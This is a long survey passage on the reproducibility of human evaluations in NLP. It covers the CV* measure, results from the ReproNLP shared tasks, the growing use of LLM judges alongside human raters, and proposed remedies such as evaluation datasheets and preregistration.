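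These percentages cover all papers with a limitations section, including the many without a human evaluation. Yang and colleagues found human evaluation in about a quarter of a similar set of papers. If all the remarks about subjectivity came from papers with a human evaluation, about a fifth of those papers would contain one. The true share is lower, because the category also includes remarks about labels in datasets. Mei and colleagues searched the full text of papers, looking only at those with a human evaluation, and found that 18% discussed any limitation of that evaluation.

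Lack of space may be part of the reason. Half of the limitations sections in 2025 had fewer than about 140 words, in which authors raised an average of three kinds of limitation. In 23% of the cases where they did mention subjectivity, they went on to explain what they had done about it, about twice as often as Thaeprasit and colleagues would expect by chance.

The figure of 1.1% for missing information is small compared with the estimate that 95% of human evaluations are not repeatable from public material. But authors can report a missing detail only if they notice it, and then they can usually add it instead. The same is true of errors in code and tables. In one case that Thomson and colleagues describe, the authors discovered a mistake in their published results only after an email about repeating the experiment prompted them to look again.

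## Do repeated evaluations give the same results?

Few published evaluations come with enough material for others to repeat them, but researchers have repeated several dozen. Whether the results were "the same" depends on what they compared. Four teams repeated a study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large differences from the published scores, but only one called its repetition unsuccessful. Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, use this case to argue for a common measure, so that teams no longer judge success by their own standards.

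### Three ways to compare results

The first way is to check how close the scores are. Belz and colleagues start from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They adjust it for small samples, because most evaluations have only one or two repetitions, and call the result CV*:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s* ÷ m) × 100

Here n is the number of scores (an original and one repetition make two), m is their mean, and s* is a corrected standard deviation. The standard deviation of a few scores tends to be too low, so the correction divides it by a constant, which is 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three. The bracket at the front also corrects for small samples.

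Before calculating CV*, researchers shift the scale to start at zero. Otherwise the same answers would give a lower CV* on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 4.

Suppose a system's fluency score is 4.0 in the original evaluation and 3.5 in the repetition, on a scale from 1 to 5. The shifted scores are 3.0 and 2.5, with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.354. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.798 gives 0.443, so CV* is 1.125 × (0.443 ÷ 2.75) × 100, or about 18. Without the shift, it would be about 13. With only two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean.

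A second way is to compare the order of the systems, usually with a rank correlation. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) adds a simpler measure, the share of pairs of systems that come in the same order in both experiments. Agreement can differ between criteria in the same study. When a laboratory repeated an evaluation of three systems that describe what the writer of a news headline intended, two of the three pairs kept their order for social acceptability, but all three were reversed for overall quality.

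The third way is to check whether the original paper's conclusions still hold. Belz and Thomson (2023), in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe a study in which raters counted how many facts in computer-written basketball reports contradicted the game's data. The original researchers concluded that their new system produced significantly fewer contradictions than two other neural systems. One laboratory that repeated the study found no significant difference, and another confirmed the finding for only one of the two rivals. Yet both repetitions would seem successful if judged by correlation alone, because the systems' average counts correlated with the original counts at 0.96 and 0.89.

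### The first repetitions

*The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG*, by Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, describes the first shared task on repeating human evaluations, held in 2021. Two years later, Belz and colleagues collected the results of six repetitions from this and two similar events, which together covered 17 quality criteria.

The lowest CV*, 6.11, came from a simple classification task in which readers decided which of two stances a computer-written football report took. They were right 91% of the time in the original study and 97% in the repetition. Ratings of simplicity had a CV* of 8.98, and the values for 14 other criteria ranged from about 12 to 39. The highest value, 72.34, came from a study of how strongly people preferred one text to another.

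Five of the six repetitions compared more than one system, and none of these five reproduced the full ranking of systems on every criterion. The ranking was the same in 3 of 13 comparisons on individual criteria.

Some of these correlations look more dramatic than they are. In one repetition, the rank correlation was −1 for both grammaticality and meaning preservation, but the study seems to have compared just two versions of a text simplifier. With two systems, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, however close their scores are, and chance alone would produce a 1 half the time.

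### Several laboratories, one experiment

If a single repetition disagrees with the original, nobody can tell which result is unusual. ReproHum, the project for which Belz and colleagues had emailed authors, therefore planned for two laboratories to repeat each experiment without consulting each other. Most of the results appeared through ReproNLP, a shared task that ran from 2023 to 2025.

The 2023 edition of ReproNLP had 12 repetitions of six experiments. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, count 19 more but describe only 17, at least one of which concerned automatic metrics. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, add eight. They expected that edition to be the last, and there seems to have been none in 2026.

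The 2025 overview collects 26 results from the three editions, and each result covers one quality criterion. CV* ranges from 1.08 to 149.72, with a median of about 19, the same as for the 17 earlier results. The organisers call values up to about 10 good (8 of the 26 results), values from about 10 to about 30 medium (13 results), and higher values poor (5 results).

These labels are based on the results of earlier repetitions, not on how much change would matter. If a system's score falls from 4.0 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, CV* is just over 10, on the border between good and medium. But in the invented evaluation of summarisers, system D led system C by 0.3 points for coherence, so a fall of that size in D's score alone would erase its lead.

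The order of systems was more stable than in the first repetitions. In 2024 and 2025, ReproHum's partner laboratories carried out 22 repetitions, each on a single criterion, and 11 of the repetitions kept every pair of systems in the original order. Across all 22, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. A reader who relies on a published ranking of two systems would still be wrong fairly often.

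The table shows some of these results, including both laboratories where two have finished.

| What raters judged | Raters in each experiment | Mean CV* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closest in meaning | 120 in each repetition | 4.11 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | 26.87 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
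| Coverage of explanations for fact-checks | 3 | 28.16 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 55.52 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| Number of redundancies in a text | 2 | 149.72 | 11 of 15 |

The paraphrase study is one of the clearest successes. Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, report strong agreement with the original findings, and the second laboratory's results were nearly identical. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repetitions.

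Repeating an evaluation can change the scores but not the ranking. When raters scored the fluency of scientific definitions on a scale from 1 to 4, the original group gave three systems 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33. Two laboratories repeated the evaluation. Raters at one gave the systems 3.12, 2.57 and 2.28, and raters at the other gave them 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81. Both new groups scored every system lower than the original group did, but they ranked the systems in the same order.

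The highest CV* in the table also exaggerates the disagreement. In the original experiment, the two researchers who had built the six systems counted 79 redundancies for one system, 41 for another, and at most one for each of the rest. The new raters counted 156 and 84 for the same two systems, and between 9 and 13 for each of the others. Both groups found those two systems far more repetitive. But CV* is close to its maximum of 200 whenever one of two scores is zero, and three systems had scored zero in the original experiment. Because those three had tied, any difference between them in the repeat experiment also counted as a change of order.

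CV* even depends on the direction of the scale. In the study of fact-checking explanations, raters ranked three explanations from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The human-written explanation had average ranks of 1.48, 1.62 and 2.18 in the three experiments, which gives a CV* of 59.6. If 3 had meant best, the same opinions would have given a CV* of 36.5. A poor CV* is therefore a reason to look at the scores, but it isn't enough on its own to show that a repetition failed.

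### A repetition in detail

In 2022, Vamvas and Sennrich published a program that checks machine translations. It highlights words in the original that the translation seems to have left out, and words in the translation that the original does not support. To measure how often the program was right, two linguists each checked about 700 highlighted passages from English texts and their German translations. They marked whether each passage was translated correctly and then chose a reason from a list.

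Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated the experiment with the same translations, instructions and rating form. The original researchers had documented their work well, but the form ran on open-source software that had since changed. Even the old version no longer worked, because other programs it needed were no longer available. The team could continue only because the original researchers had kept a snapshot of the whole setup.

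The new raters were students from Bielefeld and Munich. They were native German speakers with good English, like the original raters in Zurich, but they spoke a different variety of German. One of them studied public health, because the team could not find a second student of language technology.

When the program flagged an addition in a translation, it was right 2.3% of the time in the original evaluation and 1.95% in the repetition. For omissions, the figure fell from 36.3% to 14.2%. The program was still better at finding omissions than additions, which was the main conclusion, but the difference shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. Plátek and colleagues report a CV* of 19.56 for omissions, but this is the corrected standard deviation before dividing by the mean. The full formula gives about 87.

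The results may have differed because the two pairs of raters noticed the same omissions but disagreed about whether to call them errors. The original pair gave as their reason 107 times that the translation had left out something redundant, and each of these answers counted in the program's favour. The new pair gave this reason only 7 times. They said 103 times, compared with 25 for the original pair, that the translation was correct and only something trivial was missing. The gap is much smaller if only omissions of important information count, with the program right 18.7% of the time in the original evaluation and 13.1% in the repetition.

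A second laboratory had trouble running the software and put the task in a spreadsheet, but its result was closer to the original. Its raters found some kind of translation error in 35% of the passages highlighted as omissions, compared with 39% in the original and 22% for Plátek and colleagues. Belz and Thomson leave this experiment out of their comparison because the laboratories had dealt differently with an error in the original script. However, correcting that error barely changed Plátek's figures. Copying the rating form exactly did not guarantee a similar result, perhaps because with only two raters, personal standards matter more than the form.

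### Which evaluations are easier to repeat?

Belz and colleagues looked for properties shared by the evaluations with low CV*, and one was a larger number of raters. In 13 of the 14 results from studies with seven or more raters, CV* was below 23. This makes sense because one unusually strict person has little effect on the average of a large group. But a large group isn't always necessary, since a study of dialogue summaries with only three raters had values between 2.83 and 9.89.

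Simple tasks also seem easier to repeat. Raters had three or fewer possible answers in seven of the nine results with a CV* below 11. The two highest values came from counting tasks, one for redundancies and the other for contradicted facts. Counting takes judgment, because raters first have to decide what qualifies as a fact or a redundancy. The contradictions were also rare, and a few more can double a small count.

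Comparing outputs may give more repeatable results than scoring them one at a time. The average CV* was 16.35 for comparisons and 23.06 for scores. Raters who compare outputs cannot be stricter with every system at once, as the two new groups were with the scientific definitions, because ranking one system lower ranks another higher. Among the repetitions from 2024 and 2025, 8 of the 12 that used comparisons kept the full order of systems, as did 3 of the other 10. However, the comparisons covered at most five systems, while some of the other studies covered seven, and the full order is harder to reproduce with more systems.

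None of this shows what causes better results, because the properties tend to occur together. For example, three studies evaluated whether a text kept the meaning of another. Two of them used comparisons and had a CV* of 4.11 and 6.15, while the third used a slider from 0 to 100 and had a CV* of 29.86. The difference could come from the slider or from the number of raters, since the third study had six and the repetitions of the other two had 120 and 180. Separating the two explanations would require running the same evaluation with both methods and equally large groups of raters.

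The difference in quality between the systems probably matters too, since two almost equally good systems can easily change places. In a 2025 study, raters ranked pairs of summaries by two systems, MemSum and NeuSum. MemSum had the better average rank in the original evaluation (1.38 against 1.57) and in one repetition (1.27 against 1.33). In the other repetition, NeuSum was ahead by 1.46 to 1.49. The rank correlation between that repetition and the original is −1, although the laboratory that ran it found a difference of only 0.03 between the systems.

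### What does a failed repetition show?

An experiment can fail to replicate even if the original finding is true and the procedure is copied exactly. In the earlier example, where people prefer D's summary to C's for 60% of articles, an experiment with 100 articles has a power of only 46%. An exact repetition of a significant result would therefore miss the difference more often than not, though it would still put D ahead of C about 97% of the time. In this example, a non-significant repetition would be only weak evidence against the original finding, but a reversed order would be surprising.

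Before attributing a difference in results to a changed design, researchers also need to know how much results vary when nothing changes. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, illustrates this with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which has seven recorded weights between 87.2 and 92 grams. The two readings of 92 grams seem to date from before conservators removed dirt and corrosion. But the five later readings still range from 87.2 to 88.1 grams, so any estimate of how much the cleaning removed has to allow for that variation.

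Human evaluations rarely have such a baseline. One exception is the work of Karpinska and colleagues, who collected crowd ratings of the same stories on three days. The largest difference between two days corresponds to a CV* of about 14, so a medium result can arise without any change to the texts, questions or platform.

Different raters are another possible cause. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a comparison of how fluently five systems continued a text. They had no access to the original pool of participants, and their own raters called two texts equally fluent in 20% of answers, compared with about 37% in the original. In a second laboratory's repetition the share was about 30%, but that laboratory's results resembled those of Dinkar and colleagues more than the original. When two independent repetitions agree with each other and not with the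 original, the original is more likely to be the unusual one, though its participants may have been careful.

In other cases, the two repetitions disagree. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, asked three doctoral students to rank explanations for fact-checks of 40 claims. Their results matched the original order, with the human-written explanation first. A second laboratory's three raters put that explanation last. One of Loakman and Lin's raters also preferred a machine-written explanation, so choosing three different people could easily have changed the result.

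The gap was even larger for the meeting summaries. In each study, four raters scored them on a five-point scale. The summaries written by people averaged 4.70 in the original study and 4.60 in one repetition, but 2.40 in the other, where one machine's summaries scored higher. If that had been the only repetition, it would have looked like strong evidence against the original result.

A repetition can also fail because of a mistake in carrying it out. In an experiment with computer-generated speech, listeners chose between a new method and an older one, each combined with two different speech systems. One laboratory's results had no correlation with the original (0.001). When its researchers swapped the labels of the two speech systems, the correlation rose to 0.99. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files, but Belz and Thomson could not find out what had happened. The 2025 overview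 uses the swapped version, which has a CV* of 14.55 instead of 41.08. The correction is plausible, but accepting it mainly because it makes the results match is risky, since researchers are much less likely to look for a mix-up when a repetition succeeds.

Some failures to reproduce a result have no known explanation. In another experiment on the basketball reports, raters compared texts by three neural systems, a simple template system and people. The template system came last for grammaticality, coherence and conciseness in the original experiment and in one repetition, but first for all three in the other repetition. Neither Belz and Thomson nor the laboratory that got the unusual result could explain the difference.

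For the 2025 edition, Belz and colleagues tried using language models to determine which result was right when human evaluations disagreed. They gave the models the same instructions as the raters and assumed that an evaluation was more likely to be correct if the models' answers agreed with it. In the study of errors in scientific definitions, the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original raters, whereas the repetition had found hardly any difference between the systems. For the six systems in the slider study, the models' answers fell between the two human results.

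The models' results also agreed with the original on MemSum and NeuSum, but by only 1.33 to 1.35. That margin is smaller than the second laboratory's margin in favor of NeuSum, so it hardly settles the question. This kind of check is also circular, because researchers test language models as judges against human scores. If they then use a model to decide which human scores to trust, the model's errors become harder to detect.

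## How common is human evaluation now that language models also act as judges?

Human evaluation is still common in papers on natural language generation (NLG), but LLM judges are now slightly more common. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare a system's outputs, much as a human rater would. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of NLG papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

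### The share of papers with a human evaluation

How common human evaluation seems depends on which papers a survey counts. Howcroft and colleagues found it in 165 of the 578 papers published at INLG and ENLG from 2000 to 2019 (29%). Yang and colleagues found it in 1,711 of 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 (51%). The higher figure doesn't show that human evaluation became more common, because Howcroft's total includes papers with no system to evaluate, while Yang's includes only papers on tasks that produce open-ended text.

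In Yang's figures, the share of papers with a human evaluation declined late in the period. It was 51% in 2020, 43% in 2025 and 51% over all six years, so it must have been above 51% at some point in between. The share also varies by task. Only 26% of machine translation papers had a human evaluation. In dialogue and summarisation the share has dipped since 2023, and in question answering it has dropped steeply.

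Mei and colleagues found that, at ACL, human evaluation of long texts held steady as a share of all papers but fell as a share of long-text papers, from 192 of 289 in 2023 to 351 of 806 in 2025. The counts for all the conferences they covered follow a similar pattern.

| Year | All papers | Long-text papers | Long-text papers with human evaluation | Share of all papers | Share of long-text papers |
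|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,314 | 731 | 446 | 19% | 61% |
| 2024 | 2,810 | 871 | 573 | 20% | 66% |
| 2025 | 4,048 | 2,018 | 872 | 22% | 43% |

The share of papers about long texts rose from 31% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, which hid the drop in how often researchers used human evaluation for them.

The number of human evaluations grew by 299 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of long-text papers grew by 1,147. These counts don't show whether researchers stopped using human evaluation or many of the new papers addressed problems where it was never common. Language models classified the papers, so part of the increase in long-text papers may also come from how the models labeled the many recent papers in which chatbots give free-form answers.

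### The decline of extrinsic evaluation

Extrinsic evaluations, which test whether a text helps someone do a task, had become rare well before LLM judges appeared. Van der Lee and colleagues found them in 3 of 89 papers from 2018 (3%), compared with nearly 25% of the studies in Gkatzia and Mahamood's survey of papers from 2005 to 2014. The older survey covered only complete systems, which are easier to test in use, so the comparison probably exaggerates the decline. In the specialist papers that Howcroft and colleagues coded, 35 of 478 evaluations (7%) measured how well people performed a task.

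Extrinsic evaluation is rare because of its cost, but van der Lee and colleagues suggest that it declined because researchers had moved from complete systems to single steps in producing a text, such as choosing how to refer to an object, which have no users of their own. In 2019 they saw signs of a return to complete systems and thought that extrinsic evaluation might recover. Neither of the large 2026 surveys reports how common it is, so it is unclear whether it recovered.

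An LLM judge is a poor replacement for an extrinsic evaluation because it rates a text without using it. Yang and colleagues also found that LLM judges agreed poorly with people about how useful a text was for a task.

### Are LLM judges replacing people?

Papers with an LLM judge are more likely than other papers to include human evaluation, even though the opposite trends in the two methods suggest that one is replacing the other. In Yang's survey, 433 of the 679 papers with a judge (64%) also had a human evaluation, compared with 1,278 of the 2,655 papers without a judge (48%).

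Papers that use a language model as a judge also differ from the others in date and topic. Yang and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor is linked to human evaluation when the others are held fixed. Among papers of the same year, task and conference, those with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Papers on translation or question answering were about half as likely to include it as papers on other tasks.

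With the other factors held fixed, papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers from 2020. The confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.00, so this decline is only just significant. The unadjusted ratio is similar, at 0.84 (43 ÷ 51). Together, changes in tasks, conferences and the use of judges therefore explain little of the decline.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of LLM judges does not mean they are replacing human evaluation. The regression is evidence against the simplest kind of replacement, in which a paper uses an LLM judge instead of human raters. But it cannot show what the same researchers would have done without one.

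Suppose 100 papers on dialogue appear in one year, 60 about open-ended conversation and 40 about booking systems that a program can check. Without LLM judges, 45 of the conversation papers and 5 of the booking papers would include human evaluation. Suppose 40 of the conversation papers use an LLM judge. Of these, 30 would have included human evaluation without the judge, but 10 of those 30 omit it because they have the judge.

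Human evaluation then appears in 20 of the 40 papers with a judge (50%) and 20 of the 60 without one (33%). Papers with a judge are 1.5 times as likely to include human evaluation, even though judges have reduced the number of papers that include it from 50 to 40. Comparing only papers on the same task would not reveal this reduction, because all 100 papers are about dialogue. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that dialogue covers many different subtasks.

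The regression could also miss a decline in human evaluation that LLM judges cause across the whole field. If reviewers now accept papers without human evaluation because LLM judges exist, even authors who don't use one may stop recruiting raters. The regression would attribute that decline to the year 2025 rather than to LLM judges.

Researchers may also recruit human raters to check the judge. Of the 433 papers with both a judge and a human evaluation, 254 compared the judge's answers with people's. If the raters in those 254 papers served no other purpose, 179 of the 679 papers with a judge (26%) used people to evaluate the systems themselves. The same ratings can serve both purposes, so the true share is somewhere between 26% and 64%.

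Mei and colleagues coded by hand a set of papers that all included a human evaluation. About half also used an LLM judge, and in a fifth of those, the judge supplemented the human evaluation by assessing qualities that the human raters did not.

### Human judgements as the standard for LLM judges

Researchers test LLM judges by meta-evaluation, as they do automatic metrics, comparing the judge's assessments with people's. If the two agree well enough, researchers use the judge on far more texts than people could read. Of the papers with an LLM judge, 254 (37%) reported such a comparison. Another 179 used both people and a judge but reported no comparison, although in 76% of these papers both had assessed at least one of the same quality criteria.

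The count of 254 is approximate because a language model produced it, and pairs of researchers who read a sample of the papers agreed only 76% of the time on whether a paper contained a comparison. The trend is even less certain. Mei and colleagues report that people and LLM judges rated the same qualities in 4% of the relevant papers at EMNLP 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. They describe this as a rise, but the language model that coded the papers matched human coders only 76% of the time on this question.

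Authors sometimes rely on an earlier test of the same judge, which is reasonable only if the test covered a similar task and language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that in 23 (70%), the authors had checked the judge against people or known correct answers in at least one language. This share is higher than Yang's, perhaps because the review chose papers that mentioned the judge in the title or abstract. But one team built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali texts and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities.

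When researchers do compare language-model judges with people, the results depend on the quality being judged. Yang and colleagues collected results from 70 papers and found fairly high median correlations for overall quality, but medians near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with wide variation between studies. The correlations for fluency may be low partly because nearly all the texts are fluent, which tends to lower correlation just as it lowers agreement between raters.

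*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets of human judgements. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation with people on graded ratings, at 0.50. When it had to choose a category, its agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.84 for which answer followed an instruction to −0.24 for whether a conversation was safe. Newer models may do better, but with results this uneven, success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Dialogue researchers often use language models to check for toxic content, although toxicity and safety were among the qualities on which the tested models agreed least with people.

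### How too few raters distort the comparison

Many tests of LLM judges use only a few human evaluators. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Of these, 21 (43%) checked the judge with one to four human evaluators, and 13 (27%) used none.

If the scores of two individual raters have a correlation of R, the reliability of the mean score from *k* raters is

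Rₖ = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

Even a perfect judge, whose scores match the average opinion of an unlimited number of such raters, would have a correlation of only the square root of Rₖ with the mean of *k* raters. If R is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55 with one rater, 0.75 with three and 0.90 with ten. A team that used one rater might therefore reject an excellent judge.

Averaging can also make a judge look better than people. With the same R of 0.3, two people's scores correlate at 0.30, but one person's scores correlate at 0.41 with the mean of three others. A judge exactly as good as one person would therefore seem better than people if researchers compared it with the mean but compared people only with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which used 198 chatbot answers, the judge agreed with the mean of three ratings more than individual raters agreed with one another, and the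 paper attributes this to averaging.

Disagreement between raters can hide an LLM judge's errors. If two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, a judge that answers at random will always agree with one of them. *Beyond correlation* shows this using about 10,000 sentence pairs, for which five people had decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and the judge, which makes the judge look as good as a person.

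On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, however, the judge's alpha was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the five people agree perfectly on these pairs by selection, and a sixth person might sometimes have disagreed with them. But the judge also got some apparently clear cases wrong, which the overall figure did not show.

### Vague criteria and different groups of raters

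Adding raters will not help much if they disagree about what the question means. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and language models labelled 90 cases in a pilot study on astronomy. The people agreed only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.17), so their labels were not a dependable standard for testing a judge. Two leading models from different companies agreed more closely (kappa 0.60). A team that checked its judge only against another model would have greatly overestimated how reliable the labels were.

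Even on a task where people often disagree, a language model judge can have trouble with the cases on which they agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. When the categories were four closely related ways of handling the disputed claim, kappa was 0.54 between two people and 0.52 between the judge and a person. The paper takes this as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. But when both people chose the same category, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, so it also had difficulties of its own. The figure rose to 85% when the choice was only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

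Human raters can also agree with one another and still be the wrong standard for evaluating an LLM judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the 1,600 summaries in *SummEval*, which both experts and crowd workers had scored. The same LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' mean scores, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Replacing a very small judge model with one 64 times larger greatly improved agreement with the experts but not with the crowd workers.

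The crowd workers did not answer at random. One worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the mean of the other four, so the usual reliability check would not have revealed a problem. But their scores depended mainly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, which makes them almost useless for comparing systems. The experts' scores did distinguish between systems, but some of the experts' agreement came from a second round in which they could see one another's earlier scores. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right.

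Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite. On graded ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. However, their experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the difference may come from the tasks. Narayanan's comparison is fairer because both groups rated the same summaries, but it used only one dataset. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and LLM judges may agree because they share the same biases. If both prefer longer answers, for example, a high correlation would partly reflect that preference and not the quality of the answers.

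## What remedies have been proposed, and are they used?

Researchers have proposed forms and checklists for reporting details that published papers leave out, advice on designing stronger evaluations, and standards meant to make results easier to compare. Far fewer papers examine whether anyone follows these proposals or whether they help.

### A datasheet for each experiment

The most thorough remedy for missing information is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form for describing a single experiment. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) takes many of its questions from the attributes that Howcroft and colleagues had tried to code from published papers. The people who ran the experiment fill in these details, so coders don't have to guess them. Many questions are multiple choice, which makes the answers easier to compare.

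A second version appeared in 2022 and a third in 2024. All three have five sections. The table shows some entries from the third version, filled in for the invented evaluation of four summarisers.

| Section | Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper and resources | Where can others find the materials? | Public folder with 40 articles and 160 summaries |
| 2. Systems | What task do the systems perform? | Summarisation |
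| 3. Texts, raters and design | How many outputs per system? | 40 |
| | How did you choose them? | Simple random selection by a program |
| | Did you already know any of the raters? | Yes |
| | What training or practice did raters get? | One page of instructions, no practice |
| 4. Quality criteria (here, informativeness) | What exact question did raters see? | "How well does the summary cover the important content of the article?" |
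| | Type of quality, part assessed, compared with what? | Goodness, content, the input |
| | How did you measure agreement? | Not assessed |
| 5. Ethics | Which committee approved the experiment? | None |

Several of these answers reveal weaknesses. They also show that the group skipped practice and did not measure agreement, rather than doing both and forgetting to mention them.

In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2024) mainly tried to make the questions clearer. In the first version, a single question about the raters had eight boxes, covering whether they were experts, were paid, were known to the researchers and included any of the researchers. Users had to work out that they should tick at least four. The third version has a separate question for each point. It also has two new questions on whether raters give the same answer when they see the same item again.

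Users also match each criterion to a standard name, such as one from QCET. They base the match first on the exact question raters saw, and only as a last resort on the researchers' own name for the criterion.

Ideally, researchers complete the datasheet before the experiment, when they can still change the design, and update it if something changes. They can also complete it afterwards as a record for the paper's appendix, or use it to check that a repeat experiment has the same properties as the original.

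### Checklists and shorter reports

Authors who submit to ACL conferences must complete a much shorter form, the Responsible NLP Checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system these conferences share, introduced it in December 2021 to "inform and educate" (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*, 2021). It draws on earlier checklists, including one for machine learning papers and one for the responsible use of data (NAACL, *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*).

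In one section, on annotators and other human participants, authors state whether the paper includes the full instructions, how they recruited and paid people, whether participants consented, whether an ethics board approved the work, and what is known about participants' backgrounds. ACL accepts "no" as an answer if the authors justify it. The section does not cover the number of raters, their training or their agreement, so authors could answer "yes" to every question and still omit details that another laboratory would need.

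Mei and colleagues suggest a one-paragraph minimum for reporting a human evaluation. Their template describes their own survey in seven sentences, or about 160 words. It covers what they assessed, how they developed and tested the questions, how many papers they coded, who the coders were, how the coders trained and agreed, how they analysed the results, and where to find the guidelines. It omits pay because the coders were the paper's authors, so a group that hired raters would need to add a sentence about pay.

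The template is easy to copy, but its agreement figures differ from those in the paper's methods section, so even a complete report needs checking.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend a similar minimum, plus pay and language proficiency. For subjective topics like hate speech, they also want relevant details of raters' backgrounds, such as age or political orientation.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of patchy evaluation reports published by developers of general-purpose AI models. After reviewing 68 papers on such reporting, they designed a short card that lists the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark score with its metric and prompting method, and any safety results. They then tried to use public documents to fill in cards for three models. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could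 not establish the metric or prompting method for any.

Dhar and colleagues' card has no fields for raters, so a developer could describe a human evaluation only in the footnotes. The card could accompany a datasheet but not replace one. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether it is useful in practice.

### Advice on raters, numbers and order

A datasheet can reveal a weak experiment, but researchers also need advice on how to design a stronger one. Van der Lee and colleagues offered such advice in 2019, but some of their recommendations are far from common practice.

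| Recommendation | Common practice |
|---|---|
| Prefer a large group of readers, 100 or more for most designs | Median of 3 raters in papers from 2024 and 2025 |
| Let raters practise on very good and very bad outputs | Practice in 1 of 24 experiments |
| Vary the order of the texts and report how | 12.5% of 2018 papers gave details such as order |
| Use several seven-point questions per criterion, or continuous ranking | One question per criterion, often with five points |

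When a few experts do the evaluation, van der Lee and colleagues recommend at least three, and preferably more, for difficult tasks. Most NLG evaluations count as difficult, so the usual three raters only just meet this standard.

A study can use more readers without increasing the total amount of reading. In the invented study, three students each read 160 summaries, for a total of 480 readings. If 96 people each read five summaries instead, the total would be the same and three people would still judge each summary, but the results would depend much less on any one person's tastes.

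However, each of those 96 people would judge only five summaries, so they would have little chance to develop a consistent standard. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' experiment needed 10 to 20 stories to do so. A practice round with good and bad examples might help, but it would add to the work, especially if everyone had to practise first.

Following the advice on scales would also add work. If raters answered three questions about each criterion instead of one, the invented study would need 4,320 answers instead of 1,440. Van der Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that scores for different criteria are less closely correlated when raters see a text again for each criterion, but repeating the texts would mean even more reading.

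Many researchers use attention checks and remove anyone who fails them, but this is not clearly beneficial. Van der Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which it biased the sample towards certain demographic groups. The checks can even encourage careless answers. Yet Karpinska and colleagues found workers who had rushed through paragraph-length stories in seconds, so keeping all such ratings is hardly better. A reasonable compromise is to set the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

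### Pilots, preregistration and shared code

A pilot is a small trial run before the main experiment. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend examining each rater's pilot answers, because disagreement can come from the text, the rater or the task. In the invented study, a pilot with ten summaries might have shown that one student treated a missing date as a serious omission and the others did not. The group could then have clarified the instructions before collecting 1,440 judgements.

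Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Without it, researchers can make many small choices after seeing the results, such as when to stop recruiting, whom to exclude and which criteria to report. Van der Lee and colleagues warn that together these choices can make almost any finding look statistically significant.

Suppose the invented group compares system D with three others on three criteria, which gives nine comparisons. If D clearly won only one, the group could claim that this comparison had been its main question all along. In a preregistration, the group would state beforehand that its main question is whether D is more informative than C, and it would specify when it would exclude a rater.

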